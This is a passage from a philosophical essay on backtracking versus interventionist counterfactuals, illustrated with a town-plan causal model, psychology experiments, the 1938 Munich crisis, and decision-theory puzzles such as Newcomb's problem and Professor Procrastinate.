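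Because the rule ignores probabilities, a very unlikely possibility can change the result. In Pearl's firing squad, it is true that if a rifleman shot, the captain signalled. This is no longer true once we add a variable that lets the rifleman shoot on his own, and Vandenburgh accepts that the addition matters even if we think the rifleman is extremely unlikely to do so. Similarly, "If the town had adopted the plan, it would have gained 10" is true in a model where only support can make the town adopt the plan. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a decree makes it false.

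This is a sensible standard for a claim that something *would* have happened, which is stronger than a claim that it probably would have. But a council that wants to know what to expect needs probabilities, and Vandenburgh's rule does not include them.

His account allows antecedents of any logical complexity, so speakers can narrow the alternatives themselves. "If the town had adopted the plan without an emergency" leaves public support and the decree, with welfare at 10 or −4. Adding "or public support" leaves only the decree. Such conditions restrict the alternatives as De Aguas and Jullum's scope does.

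### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow would hold everything before the choice fixed. He evaluates a counterfactual about a choice much as Pearl does, so whatever the choice doesn't causally influence stays as it was. In the town's case, there would be no support, no emergency and no decree, and welfare would be −4.

Gallow's account also holds fixed later events that the choice would not influence. Suppose you turn down a bet that a coin will land heads, and it then lands heads. On this account, you would have won if you had taken the bet, because taking it would not have influenced the coin. Likewise, if an unrelated flood hit the town a month after it rejected the plan, the flood would still have come if the town had adopted the plan.

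Gallow applies the same reasoning to the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe. He supports this with bets from Ahmed, who is also the source of the Alice case. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that there are no miracles. One bet pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is. Another pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. You should obviously take the first.

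On Lewis's account, however, whichever bet you take, taking the other would have involved a miracle. The second bet then looks better by $1 either way, so causal decision theory recommends it. Dorr's account has the same problem, with a difference in the initial conditions in place of the miracle. Gallow's account avoids both bad recommendations because it holds that choosing differently would have changed neither the laws nor the initial conditions.

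Gallow's rule requires that the variables in a correct causal model can vary independently, but under determinism the choice can't vary independently of the laws and the initial conditions taken together. He therefore has no model for the claim that *either* the laws or the initial conditions would have been different, and his account leaves that claim neither true nor false. The account also gives no recommendation for a bet on the laws and the initial conditions together, and Gallow doubts that there is a clear right answer to it.

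Gallow doesn't describe a single complete history in which the town adopted the plan. His account lets us say that the public would still have disliked the plan and that no law would have failed, but it doesn't explain what would have led thousands of people to vote for it. A council that only wants the town's welfare can ignore this gap, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how the town could have come to adopt the plan.

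### When the facts leave the past uncertain

So far, we have known the town's actual background, because only one combination leads to rejection. Suppose instead that a newspaper reports only that a town adopted the plan. Readers can't tell whether it had public support, an emergency, a decree or some combination. Their best description of its past is a probability distribution over the seven possible backgrounds, which gives an average welfare of about 1.5.

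Liu and colleagues' method is designed for cases like this. It moves each possible actual background to the nearest one that makes the antecedent true. What if this town had rejected the plan? There is only one background that leads to rejection, so the whole distribution moves there, and welfare is 0. (Under an intervention it is about −5, as before.)

The question is harder before the vote, when the town may or may not adopt the plan. The towns that would adopt it anyway, about 40% of the total, need no change. The remaining 60% have none of the three conditions and must acquire one, but all three are equally near. If they all get a decree, expected welfare is −1.8, exactly as in the intervention before the vote. If they all get support, it is about 6.6, and if they all have an emergency, about −13.8. We still have to choose a scope even when the past is uncertain, and a scope containing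 only the decree would give −1.8.

Liu and colleagues also have a version that keeps the background variables independent of one another in the alternative history, as they are in the original model. If support, emergency and decree were independent and each could be absent, all three would sometimes be absent and the town would reject the plan. So one of them has to be present in every alternative town to guarantee adoption. Making support universal requires the smallest change, because 30% of towns already have it. Expected welfare is then −20 × 0.1 + 14 − 4 = 8.

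This gives a single answer, but for a poor reason. Nothing in the question implies that the public would have come to support the plan. The method selects public support because it was already the most common condition and because the method requires independence, and it now adds that support even in towns where an emergency would have led to adoption anyway. Liu and colleagues say independence is suitable when one wants to interpret the new distribution as describing separate sources of chance. They don't think every backtracking answer needs it, since learning that something happened often makes its possible causes dependent.

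Liu and colleagues prefer to use distance rather than a backtracking conditional, partly because the results are so sensitive to the conditional. In one small invented model, narrowing the conditional by raising its concentration parameter from 0.5 to 50 cut the distance moved from about 2.57 to 0.15. But their approach also requires choosing a measure of distance. They tested the method only on invented systems with known equations and expect it to be hard to apply to large systems.

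### Who chooses the scope

An advocate can choose support as the scope and report that adopting the plan would have gained the town 10, while an opponent can choose the decree and report a loss of 4. Both have calculated correctly, and better data about the town wouldn't show that either was wrong.

In their income example, De Aguas and Jullum asked how often an alternative history with a favourable prediction included a university degree, for people whose actual prediction was unfavourable. When they discarded the assumed pairing between actual and alternative histories and kept only the proportions in each, in 16 of 18 cases the answer could be anything from 0 to 1. Knowing how many people moved from an unfavourable prediction to a favourable one reduced the typical range to about 0.12, but that count depends on the pairing, which nobody can observe.

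The scope has to be wide enough to make the antecedent true, and there is no reason to include a condition unrelated to the vote, such as a flood. De Aguas and Jullum add that someone advising a person on getting a better decision would usually hold fixed what that person can't change, such as age or place of birth. Applying this requirement to the scope takes some care, because it concerns a person's features, while the scope concerns the background conditions that produce them.

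Beyond that, the purpose of the question should determine which parts of the past may change. To judge whether the voters chose badly, we should hold support and emergencies fixed, since the voters had to decide in the circumstances they were in. To explain why the plan failed to pass, we should allow changes to anything that might have persuaded them, including an emergency. An adviser also has reason to care about what she can change. The modeller can implement any of these choices but has no special authority to make them, so the person asking the question should set the scope, preferably before seeing the results. If that person can't decide, the modeller can report both −4 for a decree and 10 for a change in public opinion, instead of an average that describes neither.

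## How people and historians understand such questions

People who ask what would have happened if a town had adopted a plan rarely say which parts of the past may change, so listeners have to guess. Psychologists have studied how people make this guess, mostly with imaginary machines and other small systems. The experimenter can tell participants every causal rule in such a system and then see which rules they keep when they imagine that something had been different.

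### Machines with four components

The most common machine works like Pearl's firing squad. Component A makes B and C operate, and B and C make D operate. In one version, either B or C is enough for D, and in another, D needs both. In the first version, if all four components are operating, would D have operated if B had not? Someone who overrides only B says yes, and someone who backtracks to A says no.

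Early results conflicted. When Steven Sloman and David Lagnado described this structure to participants in 2005, 80% said that D would still have occurred without B, and 79% said that A would have too. Both answers fit the intervention reading. But when Rips (2010) asked people about machines in which A and B cause C, people often inferred that if the effect had been different, a cause would have been different too. Rips and Edwards (2013), in *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning*, used the four-component machine and found that almost everyone backtracked if the causal links always worked and the question was about a component that "had not operated".

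Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013) noticed in *Back on track* that Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about D before A, while Rips and Edwards had let people answer in any order. Most of Rips and Edwards's participants worked through the diagram from left to right, starting with A, the cause. Perhaps thinking about the cause first made them more willing to change it.

To check this, Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the Rips and Edwards study online with 40 participants, who each answered 72 questions about eight machines. The average answers closely matched the earlier ones, with a correlation of 0.92. On the machine where D needs both B and C and the links always work, 24 participants backtracked and 8 overrode only B.

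They then recruited 320 people and gave each of them a single machine. Half of the participants had to answer about A before they saw the question about D, and the other half answered in the opposite order. (For some, all the components were idle, and the question was what would have happened if B *had* operated.)

| Question that came first | Backtracked | Overrode only B | Fitted neither reading |
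|---|---|---|---|
| About the cause, A | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| About the effect, D | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Asking about the effect first cut backtracking from about 23% of participants to 9%. In either order, about half of the participants gave answers that fitted neither reading. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people answer one question at a time and try to make each new answer fit the last, rather than working out a whole alternative history. Someone who has said that D would still operate has to say that C would too, and she notices only when she reaches A that A should have made B operate as well. She can then suppose that B was faulty, or that C started by itself.

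Question order can't be the whole explanation. Most people in the repeated study backtracked on the machine described above, but fewer than a quarter did in the larger study, even when the question about A came first. Gerstenberg and colleagues speculate that answering dozens of questions about contrasting machines encourages people to think about the system as a whole. Le and Ganea, who extended Rips's work, also found that adults tend to answer backtracking questions inconsistently.

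If people treat plans as they treat machines, a pollster could get different answers about the same town by changing the order of her questions. Someone who has just answered "Would the public have supported the plan?" is more likely to imagine a town that supported it and put its welfare at 10. Someone who hears only "How would the town have done?" is more likely to assume public opinion is unchanged and answer −4.

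### A model that fits people's answers

Lucas and Kemp tested their model, which includes the stability rule used earlier for the town, in six experiments. The experiments were about hormones in mice, a subject on which few people have strong opinions. They recruited 111 people for the counterfactual questions but kept only the 64 who answered nine simple check questions correctly, so their results apply to careful readers.

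In one experiment, two unrelated hormones were each rare, but a certain mouse had both. Participants estimated the chance that the mouse would still have had the second hormone if the first had been absent. Their average was 0.53 when the question was about observing the absence, and 0.72 when a special food had prevented the first hormone. Other participants, who didn't know which hormones the mouse had, gave averages of 0.41 and 0.46 for the same two questions. People therefore carried over facts about the actual mouse, but with much less confidence than Pearl's method implies, since it would give a probability of 1 in both cases.

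Another experiment used a chain in which hormone A causes B and B causes C, with all three present. Participants were more likely to say that A would still be present if a special food had prevented B than if someone had merely observed that B was absent. They distinguished intervention from backtracking when the question made the difference explicit.

Lucas and Kemp also tested the idea that people change as little as possible. Either of two common hormones was enough to produce a third, and all three were absent in the mouse. If the third had been present, one of the first two would have been enough to explain it. But participants thought that each of those two was more likely than not to have been present, so many must have imagined both. This counts against Hiddleston's and Vandenburgh's rules as descriptions of how people think, because both rules exclude a history with an unnecessary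 change.

Across all six experiments, the predictions of Lucas and Kemp's model had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average answers. The rival models did worse:

| Model | Correlation with average answers |
|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's model | 0.95 |
| A mixture of Pearl's model and one that ignores what actually happened | 0.83 |
| Rips's model, which allows only minimal changes | 0.70 |
| A model that ignores what actually happened | 0.66 |
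| Pearl's model | 0.21 |

The figure for Pearl's model is low partly because its predictions are so definite. People who are unsure, or who guess, give answers near the middle of the scale, and the stability rule also tends to produce middling predictions. When Lucas and Kemp added random guessing to Pearl's model to account for this, its errors shrank a great deal but were still more than twice as large as their own model's. On data from Rips's four experiments, however, their model scored 0.86 and Rips's scored 0.85. Their model's large advantage over Rips's comes from experiments they designed to tell the models apart.

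A stability of 0.53 best fitted the answers. Using this value for all three of the town's background variables gives an expected welfare of about 1.2 after adoption. But the value comes from questions about hormones, which are all the same kind of thing, and people may not find support, emergencies and decrees equally easy to imagine changing. Lucas and Kemp cite a 1991 study by Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo, in which people more readily imagined changing voluntary choices than events outside anyone's control, such as an asthma attack.

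A decree is clearly a voluntary choice and an emergency usually isn't, but public support is harder to classify. Suppose things that people choose have a stability of 0.5 and everything else has a stability of 0.95. Expected welfare is then about 7.4 if listeners think of public opinion as something people choose, and about −1.5 if they think of it as a fixed condition. Two people could therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the town made a mistake, because one of them finds it easier to imagine the public changing its mind.

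### Wording and other cues

Small changes in wording can indicate how the antecedent came about. In the Rips and Edwards study, people backtracked less when a component "had failed" than when it "had not operated". A failure suggests a fault in the component itself, so people need not look for an earlier cause. They also backtracked less when a component's causes only "usually" made it operate, since it might then have stayed off by chance. In explaining their answers, participants often mentioned that an earlier component was off or that a connection was unreliable.

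Questions about plans can contain similar cues. "If the clerk had recorded the vote wrongly" describes a fault that leaves public opinion unchanged. "If the town had chosen the plan" describes a vote working normally, just as "operated" describes a component working normally, so people may look for reasons behind the choice. This is a guess based on questions about machines, but anyone who wants the intervention reading can avoid the problem by saying how the vote changed.

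The phrase "would have to have", which Lewis thought often signals backtracking, appears in the main clause. The experiments on wording varied the "if" clause, so they don't show how strongly this phrase affects listeners. But people who use it do seem to be asking for something different. In a passage quoted by von Kügelgen and colleagues, Woodward accepts backtracking for questions about how the past "would have had to have been different", and thinks it important for diagnosis. For the town, the correct reply is that there would have to have been public support, an emergency or a decree. This reply lists requirements but gives no single figure for welfare.

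Listeners also assume that a question has a point. Lucas and Kemp discuss a chain in which A causes B, and someone asks whether A would have been present if B had been absent. If an intervention removed B, B's absence is no evidence about A, so the question seems pointless. Listeners therefore have a reason to backtrack. The intervention reading sounds more natural if the speaker has just asked about an effect of B, because the two questions then form a sensible contrast.

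A claim, like a question, can influence whether people backtrack. In *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals*, Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman (2014) propose that people backtrack only when they need to in order to make a claim true. In one example, a speaker says of John, who is at a birthday party, "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't have brought a gift." Drinking doesn't cause anyone to bring a gift, so the claim makes sense only if John would not have been at the party. The comparison claim, that he wouldn't have acted wildly if he hadn't been drinking, needs no backtracking because the drinking is enough to explain his behavior.

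The experiment used seven scenarios of this kind, and 128 participants passed the attention checks. They judged whether the speaker was asking the listener to assume that the common cause was absent (here, that John was not at the party). They agreed more often for claims like the one about the gift. The difference was statistically clear but moderate, and they sometimes agreed for the other claims too. A second experiment used a machine in which A causes both B and C, and all three were off. After reading "If B were operating, then C would be operating," about 68% of the 37 people in this group concluded that A would be operating.

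An advocate might say, "If the town had adopted the plan, it would have gained 10." Under the town's equations, this is true only if the public supported the plan, so a cooperative listener may assume that support. The advocate then seems to have made a point about the plan, even though it works only under a condition the listener supplied.

### From machines to decisions

Machines differ from towns in ways that could affect the result. A machine component has no reasons for operating, and participants know exactly what makes it operate, whereas a vote has thousands of causes that most people asking about it don't know. John's drinking is something a person does, but participants were interpreting a remark about him, not judging whether he should have stopped.

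The most direct evidence about decisions concerns people's own choices. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people who deliberate treat their choice as an intervention, and so infer nothing from it about its usual causes. Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, supported this with four experiments. In two, participants chose according to what their options would cause, even where statistics alone would have favoured a different choice. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. Exceptions include self-deception, in which people choose an act because it would be a good sign about themselves.

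These results cover first-person questions, such as the leader's question about a decree. We can't infer from them how the council in the next valley will understand a question about other people's votes, especially as the council has good reason to look for the voters' motives.

The margin of the vote may also matter. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann argue that people change earlier events partly because they need to explain the situation they have been asked to imagine. As Lucas and Kemp describe this account, people leave the causes of the antecedent alone unless the antecedent would then be too surprising. In that case, they change its causes until it no longer is, and then the causes of those causes if necessary. It would not be very surprising if the chair of a tied council had voted the other way, so listeners can leave the past as it was. The adoption of a plan that lost by 7,000 votes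 to 3,000 needs more explanation, and on this account listeners would probably imagine that public opinion had been different.

None of the experiments described here asked about a plan that a group had rejected. The effects of question order and wording will probably also apply to questions about such plans, because they seem to come from how people handle questions in general. The percentages varied a great deal even between studies of the same machine, so we can't use them to predict how many people would backtrack about a referendum.

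### Rewriting history

Historians and political scientists often ask counterfactual questions about group decisions, and they have proposed rules for asking them well. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, in their 1996 edited book *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, recommend the *minimal-rewrite rule*, which is that a good historical counterfactual should change as few well-established facts as possible. The rule excludes fantasies such as Napoleon with a modern air force. It also discourages historians from changing several things at once and then attributing the result to only one of them.

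The rule helps less in choosing between a scenario where the town's voters switch sides for no stated reason and one where a campaign persuades them. A historian who counts only the changed facts will favour the unexplained switch, because it changes only the result. One who also counts departures from normal human behaviour may prefer the campaign, although it changes several weeks of history.

The philosopher Jon Elster made a stronger demand in *Logic and Society* (1978). The antecedent must be something that real history could have produced from some earlier time. Elster discussed the economic historian Robert Fogel, who had estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways. Fogel considered whether people might then have developed motor vehicles sooner. To support such a claim, Fogel would need a theory of how inventions come about. But a good theory might also imply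 that somebody was bound to build railways, in which case there is no possible history without them.

The town example raises the same difficulty, because the better we understand what people wanted, the harder it is to see how they could have adopted the plan. To meet Elster's demand, we have to go back to a time before support, emergency and decree had all taken the value 0. The demand doesn't specify which one to change, so a decree would satisfy it as well as a shift in public opinion would.

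The philosopher Julian Reiss wrote in 2009 that "counterfactuals in history are backtracking", as quoted by von Kügelgen and colleagues. On this view, historians who imagine a different decision ask what would have led to it. They include those earlier changes when they work out what would have followed, instead of changing only the decision.

### Czechoslovakia in 1938

In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany three times to negotiate, and at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take it. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March, and by September 1939 Britain was at war. What would have happened if Britain had confronted Hitler over Czechoslovakia?

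On the intervention reading, the British government refuses to make the Munich agreement and says it will fight if Germany attacks. Everything earlier stays as it was. Chamberlain is still prime minister, France is still reluctant to fight, and British rearmament is only as far along as it actually was. Hitler has also met Chamberlain twice that month and has reason to doubt that Chamberlain means it. If war follows, Britain fights without the extra year in which it built up its air defences, but Germany also loses a year of preparation. Historians still disagree about which side gained more from the delay.

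This version doesn't need a large change in the past. Chamberlain was inclined to accept the increased demands that Hitler made at their second meeting. His foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had supported him but changed his mind overnight, and on 25 September he told the cabinet that he could not press the Czechs to agree. The cabinet did not accept the new terms, and the government mobilised the navy a few days later. Since Halifax did change his mind, it isn't far-fetched that he and his colleagues might have held firm until the end of the month.

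Now suppose that Britain's leader must also be different, because Chamberlain was too committed to a settlement to refuse one. Winston Churchill is the obvious candidate, but he had been out of government since 1929, and most Conservative MPs supported Chamberlain. Something would have had to change their minds, probably months earlier. A Churchill government would then have had time to rearm faster and look for allies, perhaps including the Soviet Union. Hitler would have known he faced Churchill and might not have let the crisis go so far. If war was avoided in this history, the refusal in September might be only a small part of the reason. Like public support in the town, Churchill's government leads to the decision and also helps it succeed.

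A change in the cabinet could have the opposite effect. Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, resigned in protest after Munich. If he, Halifax and several others had threatened to resign a week earlier and forced Chamberlain to refuse Hitler's demands, Chamberlain would have confronted Hitler after losing control of his own government. Hitler might have taken this as a sign of weakness, and the threat of war would have been less likely to stop him than the same threat from a united cabinet.

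There are at least three possible histories in which Britain confronts Hitler, and the reasons to expect peace or war differ among them. A historian who says only that Britain "should have stood firm" hasn't said which one she means.

The case supports Reiss insofar as a historian has to consider how the decision could have come about. But she may do this only to show that the decision was possible, and then choose the cause that affects the outcome least. Halifax's change of mind serves this purpose, much as the decree does in the town example. It explains the decision without adding a new army or alliance, and the result is close to what the intervention reading gives. Woodward likewise separates the question of how the past would have had to be different from the question of whether one event caused another. Whether the Munich agreement made war more likely is a question of the second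 kind, and assuming a stronger Britain under Churchill would confuse the answer.

Backtracking also has to stop somewhere. If a historian explains the refusal by supposing that Churchill was prime minister, we can ask why the Conservatives chose him, and then why they had become so worried about Germany. Sooner or later she supposes a change that she doesn't explain. She is then treating that change much as Pearl treats a decision, and her question has become "What if Churchill had been prime minister?" This is a good question, but we can't learn from its answer what Chamberlain's government would have achieved by refusing.

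Reiss's claim is harder to reject when no small, late change could have led to a different decision. If every minister had consistently agreed with Chamberlain, a refusal in the last week of September would have been as hard to explain as 2,001 voters changing their minds in the polling booth. A historian could still ask what such a refusal would have caused, but could no longer present it as something that might easily have happened.

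## Which reading should guide advice

A historian who uses the wrong reading misleads her readers, but an adviser who does so may lead someone to act for a benefit that doesn't exist. In an example Gallow takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, two people are on a roof. One warns that a jump would be fatal, and the other, who has no death wish, replies that there would be a net. The first speaker is talking about what a jump would cause, and the second about what would have had to come before it. Gallow accepts both claims, but Jackson thought the second was false as a counterfactual.

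Whoever is right about that, the man can use only the first claim to decide whether to jump. If he jumps because he reasons that there would be a net, he will die. His own claim is useful to other people, since a friend who hears that he is going to jump on Saturday can infer that there will be a net by then. He could also make it a rule never to jump without a net, but he would still have to look over the edge to check for one.

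"If the town had adopted the plan, the public would have supported it" resembles the claim about the net. It may be sensible to say this about the town, but a leader who decrees the plan because of it will find no such support.

### What the chooser can affect

Causal decision theorists turn this thought into a general rule: when comparing options, hold fixed whatever the choice can't influence. In the version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, the value of an option *x* is

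*U*(*x*) = Σ Pr(if *x* were done, *o* would result) × *D*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and *D*(*o*) is how desirable each one is. The conditional inside the brackets must not backtrack.

Suppose the town's leader applies this on the morning of the vote, before she knows whether there is public support or an emergency. Expected welfare is −1.8 if she decrees the plan, as in Pearl's forecast, and about 0.7 if she does nothing and lets the town decide in its usual way. She shouldn't issue the decree, because it makes a difference only when there is neither support nor an emergency, which has a 63% chance, and it then lowers welfare by 4.

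Gibbard and Harper defended the rule with a story about King Solomon, which Craig (1987) summarises in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*. Solomon is considering adultery. He learns that kings without charisma tend to face revolts, that charisma is entirely genetic, and that giving in to such temptations is a sign of lacking it. He would be glad to learn that he will resist, since this would suggest that his throne is safe. But resisting can't change his genes, so resisting to protect his throne would be irrational. Gibbard and Harper wanted an act's value to measure what it can bring about, rather than "the degree to which news of the act ought to cheer the agent".

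They thought Newcomb's problem, with its predictor and two boxes, had the same structure. If the open box holds $1,000, the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time, Craig calculates that people who take only the closed box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. But a causal decision theorist takes both, because the player gets $1,000 more that way whatever is already in the closed box.

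Lewis agreed, and admitted that people who reason like him usually leave with $1,000 while those who take one box become millionaires. He answered the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" by saying that the riches were reserved for the irrational. He held that a player who took both boxes and got $1,000 would have got nothing by taking one.

### Horgan's case for backtracking

In 1981, Terence Horgan argued that the player should backtrack. As Craig describes it, Horgan started from Lewis's admission that people can resolve the vagueness of counterfactuals in more than one way. He proposed a resolution that puts the predictor's accuracy ahead of a perfect match with the past. On this reading, if a player who took one box had taken both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the closed box empty. She would have been far poorer, so taking one box was right.

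Horgan argued for this resolution over Lewis's on the grounds that the player is almost certain that the prediction matches her choice, even if she has no opinion about what she will choose. Worlds in which the predictor is wrong are therefore almost certainly not actual, and she can ignore them. She is left comparing $1,000,000 from taking one box with $1,000 from taking both. Horgan thought that Lewis's side had no comparable argument. Its defenders could only repeat that the contents of the box would be the same whatever the player did, which already assumes Lewis's resolution.

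Ellery Eells replied that Horgan's argument was circular too. The claim that the player is bound to get one of those two results whichever way she chooses is about what would happen if she chose differently, and it is true only if we backtrack. Horgan answered that he had meant something weaker, that the player's evidence for the match doesn't include any evidence about which choice she will make. This is a fact about her evidence and involves no counterfactual.

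This answer seems right, but it doesn't establish Horgan's conclusion. A two-boxer can agree that the predictor is almost certainly correct and still deny that this makes the other worlds irrelevant, because she thinks the point of deliberating is to ask what would happen if she did something she won't in fact do. Horgan came to a similar view and called the debate a "hopeless stalemate". Two-boxers can decline to defend their resolution in terms that avoid counterfactuals.

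Craig thinks Horgan gave up too soon. He argues that in a dispute about how to read counterfactuals, both sides should justify their reading without using counterfactuals, and that only the one-boxer can. He adds that if taking both boxes led to death, a two-boxer who followed her principle would die. But this repeats Lewis's taunt with higher stakes, and a two-boxer will again reply that the outcome was settled before she chose.

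In a later essay, Horgan dropped the counterfactuals and relied only on the player's knowledge that her choice will match the prediction. He still couldn't show that one-boxing was the only rational choice, and he concluded that two genuine principles of rationality conflict here. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post that quotes the essay, objects that nobody could have such knowledge without knowing either both the prediction and the choice, or a mechanism that links them and leaves nothing to decide. This seems hasty, because I can know that a good thermometer's reading matches the temperature without knowing the reading or the temperature, and the predictor was right about earlier players even though they were deliberating too.

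Few people doubt that the choice in Newcomb's problem depends on which reading is correct, but John Martin Fischer did. He claimed that someone could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes, because taking both is better whatever the closed box contains. Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this combination fails.

The town's leader doesn't have to wait for the stalemate to end, because her choice is easier than Newcomb's problem. In the town model, the decision agrees with public opinion about 90% of the time, as often as Craig's predictor is right. She can't copy Horgan's reasoning and conclude that the public will support the plan if she decrees it, because the 90% reflects how towns usually reach their decisions. Among towns with a decree, only 30% have public support, the same as among towns in general. Horgan stipulated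 that the predictor had been right about almost everyone who took both boxes and almost everyone who took one, and decrees don't meet that kind of condition. Even someone who judges acts purely as evidence gets −1.8 for a decree.

A harder case is a resident who is deciding whether to vote for the plan and thinks that people like her will probably vote as she does. Her vote can't change theirs, but it may be a sign of how they will vote. Ahmed counts voting among the real cases that resemble Newcomb's problem. One piece of evidence is that in a 1992 Canadian referendum, students who planned to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than those who planned to vote No. José Luis Bermúdez, whom *Against Newcomb* quotes, points out that they may have planned to vote Yes *because* they expected Yes to win. In that case, they were not treating their own votes as evidence.

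Bermúdez also defends an old reply to cases like Solomon's. If public enthusiasm for the plan influences the resident by making her want to vote for it, she can notice that desire. Once she has taken it into account, she learns nothing more about the public from voting.

Other theorists let her backtrack part of the way. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* explains that in *functional decision theory*, a person asks what would happen if her way of making decisions produced a different result. If the predictor has modelled that way of deciding, its prediction would change too, and she should take one box. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer would stay as it was, so she could smoke. By the same reasoning, our resident could count the votes of people who decide exactly as she does, but not public opinion formed before any of them began to think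 about the vote. However, the theory also implies that a player who can *see* the million dollars in the box should still leave the $1,000 behind. Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, finds this very counterintuitive.

### Three people ask about the same plan

Whatever one thinks of Newcomb's problem, most people who ask about a plan can control only some of the causes of its adoption. Suppose three of them ask about the town. The first is a council that has taken over the leader's power to issue decrees and can do nothing else. The second is a campaigner who can win over the public. Both know that the town rejected the plan, that the plan had no public support, and that there was no emergency. The third is a bank forecaster who has heard only that a similar town passed the plan and has to decide whether to lend that town money.

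| Who asks | The right figure | What to do | The mistake made with another figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council able only to decree | −4, compared with 0 for doing nothing | Leave the plan alone | With 10 or 1.5, it decrees the plan and the town loses 4 |
| Campaigner able to win support | 10, compared with 0 for doing nothing | Campaign if this costs less than 10 | With −4, she gives up a gain of 10; with 1.5, she rejects a campaign that costs 3 |
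| Forecaster who hears that the plan passed | 1.5 on average | Lend if a town with that expected welfare is a good risk | With −4, she turns away a reasonable borrower; with 10, she overlooks the towns in an emergency |

The forecaster's figure is the most tempting one to misuse, because it comes straight from observing towns that adopted the plan. Readers can mistake it for a reason to adopt because it is above 0, the welfare of every town that rejected the plan. That difference doesn't measure what any town would gain by changing its decision, because the towns that adopted the plan were in a different situation from those that rejected it.

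The table omits the backtracking figure of 1.0 because it averages over several histories, and nobody on the list can choose to bring about that mixture. The council can only issue a decree, and the campaigner can only offer support. The figure might interest someone who wants to know how the town would have fared if events had gone differently, but it is hard to think of a decision for which it is the right one.

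The campaigner also has to allow for failure. If her campaign has a 40% chance of winning over the public, its average value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, because if it fails, the town rejects the plan again and stays at 0. This assumes the town votes on the plan. If the council imposed the plan whatever the campaign's result, a failed campaign would leave the town at −4, and the average would fall to 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6.

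### Plans that people might not carry out

Advice about a plan also depends on what people do after adopting it. *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, 1986) considers whether Professor Procrastinate should accept an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing would stop him from writing it. The book would then go unreviewed, which would be the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less suitable will write an adequate review.

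*Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he should decline, because we should judge his options by what he would actually go on to do. They agree that he ought to both accept and write the review, so they have to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

*Possibilists*, such as Michael Zimmerman, say that Procrastinate should accept the invitation, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. They complain that actualists let people escape an obligation by being the sort of person who wouldn't fulfil it. Actualists reply that if Procrastinate accepts, the result will be the worst one available.

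This dispute is distinct from the one about backtracking, but the actualist answer depends on how we read the counterfactual. If we backtrack, we might say that Procrastinate would have accepted only if he were more diligent, in which case he would have written the review. An actualist would then tell him to accept. To avoid this, actualists have to hold his character fixed. Possibilists need only claim that he *could* write the review, so they don't have to show that he would under any reading.

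The town has the same problem if its people won't do their part in a plan they dislike. Welfare is 10 if they adopt the plan and carry it out, 0 if they reject it, and −4 if they adopt it but don't carry it out. An actualist adviser tells the town to reject the plan, while a possibilist tells the people to adopt it and do their part.

However, possibilism concerns what an agent could do herself. A council can't carry out the plan on behalf of thousands of residents, so even a possibilist would treat their reluctance as part of the council's circumstances. The dispute arises only if the adviser is speaking to the people who would have to do the work and we can treat them as a single agent, since an individual resident can't carry out the plan for the others either.

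It is often uncertain whether people will cooperate. If they do their part with probability *q*, adopting the plan changes expected welfare by 14*q* − 4, which is positive when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%. The adviser needs an estimate of *q* for the people as they are. She shouldn't get it from towns that chose the plan, because in many of those towns, the reason they chose it also led their people to cooperate.

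Douglas Portmore has proposed a compromise that counts only the options a person can secure by what he intends now. If Procrastinate could ensure that he writes the review by promising his editor a large sum for missing the deadline, he should accept and make the promise. If nothing he could resolve today would get the review written, he should decline. This seems the most useful approach for an adviser, since it leads her to look for whatever would make people cooperate. If the town could get everyone to do their part by adding payments to the plan, it should adopt both, provided that the payments cost less than 10.

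### When the choice is a bet on the past

The causal decision theorist's rule has a problem when the choice is itself a bet about the past. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Suzie has to take one of two bets on *P*, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
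| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet and that earlier events determine which one she will take. She can't affect the past, so a causal decision theorist would tell her to hold *P* fixed. Bet 1 is then better by $9 whether *P* is true or false. But she knows in advance that if she takes Bet 1, *P* is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks causal decision theory is wrong to recommend Bet 1.

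*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, leans toward the opposite intuition about a bet of this kind. It finds Ahmed's case about laws more troubling. In that case, someone who wants only to speak the truth ends up denying a law she firmly believes.

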